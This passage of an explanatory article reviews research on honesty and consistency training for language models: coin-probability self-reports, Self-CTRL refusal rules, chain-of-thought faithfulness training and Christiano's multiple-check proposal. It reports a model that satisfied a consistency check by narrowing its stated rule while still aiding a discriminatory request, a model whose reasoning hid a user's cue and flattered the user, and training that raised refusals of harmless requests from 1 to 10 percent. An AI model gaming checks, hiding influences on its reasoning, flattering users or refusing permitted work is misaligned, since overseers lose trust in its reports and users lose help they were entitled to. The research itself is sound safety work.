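Their first experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with a name and its own probability of heads. Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate flips of every coin, but the researchers told it the probabilities for only 50. They then asked it to state the probabilities for 40 of the others and scored each statement p against a sample of the model's own flips:

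score = [h ln p + t ln(1 − p)] / (h + t)

Here h and t are the numbers of heads and tails. If the model produces 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated probability of heads of 0.7 scores −0.61, while 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. The score is highest when the stated probability equals the fraction of heads the model produces.

The researchers scored the stated probabilities with R², which is 1 if every probability is exact and 0 if they are no better than giving the average for every coin. Measured against the model's own flips, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 for the 40 coins used in this training and from 0.24 to 0.64 for ten coins left out of it. A comparison model that had learned the true probabilities of the 40 coins did about as well on those ten, with 0.62.

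The statements also moved closer to the true probabilities, even though the reward didn't use those probabilities, because the model had already learned to flip the coins at roughly the right rates. If it had learned to produce 70 percent heads for a coin whose true rate was 40 percent, the reward would have favored stating 70 percent, which would match the model's behavior but be wrong about the coin.

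The second experiment concerned the requests a model refuses. The model wrote a rule for each kind of request, such as those involving discrimination, and separately responded to individual requests. Copies of the model with different ethical instructions judged whether each response followed the rule. To test the result, Pres and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use the rules to write requests that the model should refuse. The model refused 36 percent of them before its rules were trained and 92 percent afterward.

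Part of this improvement may come from rules that cover only extreme cases. In one example, a user asks the model to read applicants' personal statements and pick out candidates from minority backgrounds who might struggle with a university's traditional values. The original model's rule prohibited discriminatory content, but the model offered to help, so its consistency score was 0. After training on rules, the model still complied, but its rule now prohibited things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives, and it scored a perfect 1. The model trained on behaviour also scored 1, but it refused the request.

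The narrower rule describes the model's behavior more accurately. An auditor who read it would learn that the model doesn't reliably refuse discriminatory requests, which they couldn't have learned from the original rule. The narrower rule also helped Gemini predict the model's responses to a separate set of 400 borderline requests, whereas the original rules had made its predictions slightly worse. But a user who saw only a higher consistency score couldn't tell whether the model was behaving better or had lowered its stated standards.

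Training on behaviour reduced the success rate of harmful requests on a standard safety test from 15 to 0.5 percent, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 10 percent. Accuracy on MMLU stayed within about two points of its original 62 percent in every version.

The researchers had to prevent models from becoming consistent in useless ways. Without safeguards, models tended to adopt the rule "be safe" for every kind of request, and that rule excludes almost nothing. As safeguards, the researchers asked for specific rules, used judges with conflicting ethical views, and penalized unnecessary refusals. The training data also has to include both requests the model complies with and requests it refuses. Qwen3-8B complied with so many of the requests that the data gave little evidence of where its rules should draw the line.

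### Getting the reasoning to admit an influence

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to disclose the kind of hints that chains of thought often leave out. Their method has four main steps:

1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and again without it.
2. A second model reads the chain of thought written with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
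3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the prediction succeeds.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

In one test, a user describes eating the last doughnut after their husband said he was saving it. The user asks whether this was wrong and suggests it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed and reasoned that the offense was minor. After training, it wrote that it would normally call the act wrong but would adjust its response to match the user's view. The answer was just as sycophantic, but a reader could now see why the model gave it.

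On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers that the second model detected rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. The method also helped with cues and question sets that Hase and Potts had left out of training. But it barely helped when a cue pointed away from an answer instead of toward one. It improved predictions about more general follow-up questions by only about 2 percentage points, and training on cues didn't help with those questions.

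Accuracy usually changed by no more than 1 or 2 points, mostly downward, which is unsurprising because the method doesn't reward correct answers. The method still helps a user who has no answer key, because if the reasoning shows that an answer came from the user's own suggestion, the user knows not to treat the answer as independent support for it.

### Could enough checks make honesty the easiest policy?

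The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests that many consistency conditions together might achieve what a single one can't. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) describes a hypothetical model that has learned to predict both English and French text. People who don't know French want it to answer questions about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar and definitions in reference books, but they can't check what it says about tone.

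Christiano proposes training the model to be accurate on grammar and definitions and at least plausible on tone. People can then add checks, such as whether its account of a sentence's tone fits the literal meaning, or whether it describes the same expression compatibly in different contexts. Each check rules out some ways of answering badly. Christiano hopes that telling the truth might eventually be the easiest remaining policy for the model to learn. The main worry is that the model will learn to tell people what they want to hear.

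A commenter replied that the checks would make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more accurate. The commenter argued that a completely honest model would pass them, but so might a coherent model that was often wrong, or a model with any degree of honesty in between. The commenter put the chance of a negative result in such experiments above 80 percent. Christiano answered that staying coherent under any investigation takes a lot of work and requires understanding what people mean by the terms, and thought the chance of a strong positive result might be about 50 percent.

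The main question is whether a false account that passes every check is harder to learn than the truth. With only one check, a false account can be very easy to learn, as it was for the model that answered 0. That case isn't a fair test of Christiano's proposal, which uses many checks and trains the model on correct answers wherever people have them. The narrower rules in *Self-CTRL* are a more relevant warning, because the model there satisfied a demanding check in a way its designers might not have wanted, despite several safeguards.

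More checks help most when they connect an unknown answer to answers people can verify. If the unknown answer follows entirely from verified ones, an answer that passes the check must be correct. The commenter doubted that many important questions are like this. For other questions, researchers could run Christiano's experiment by withholding answers they already have during training. Bilingual speakers would grade the model's claims about tone only afterward, which would show whether the checks had made the model accurate or just made its errors harder to catch.
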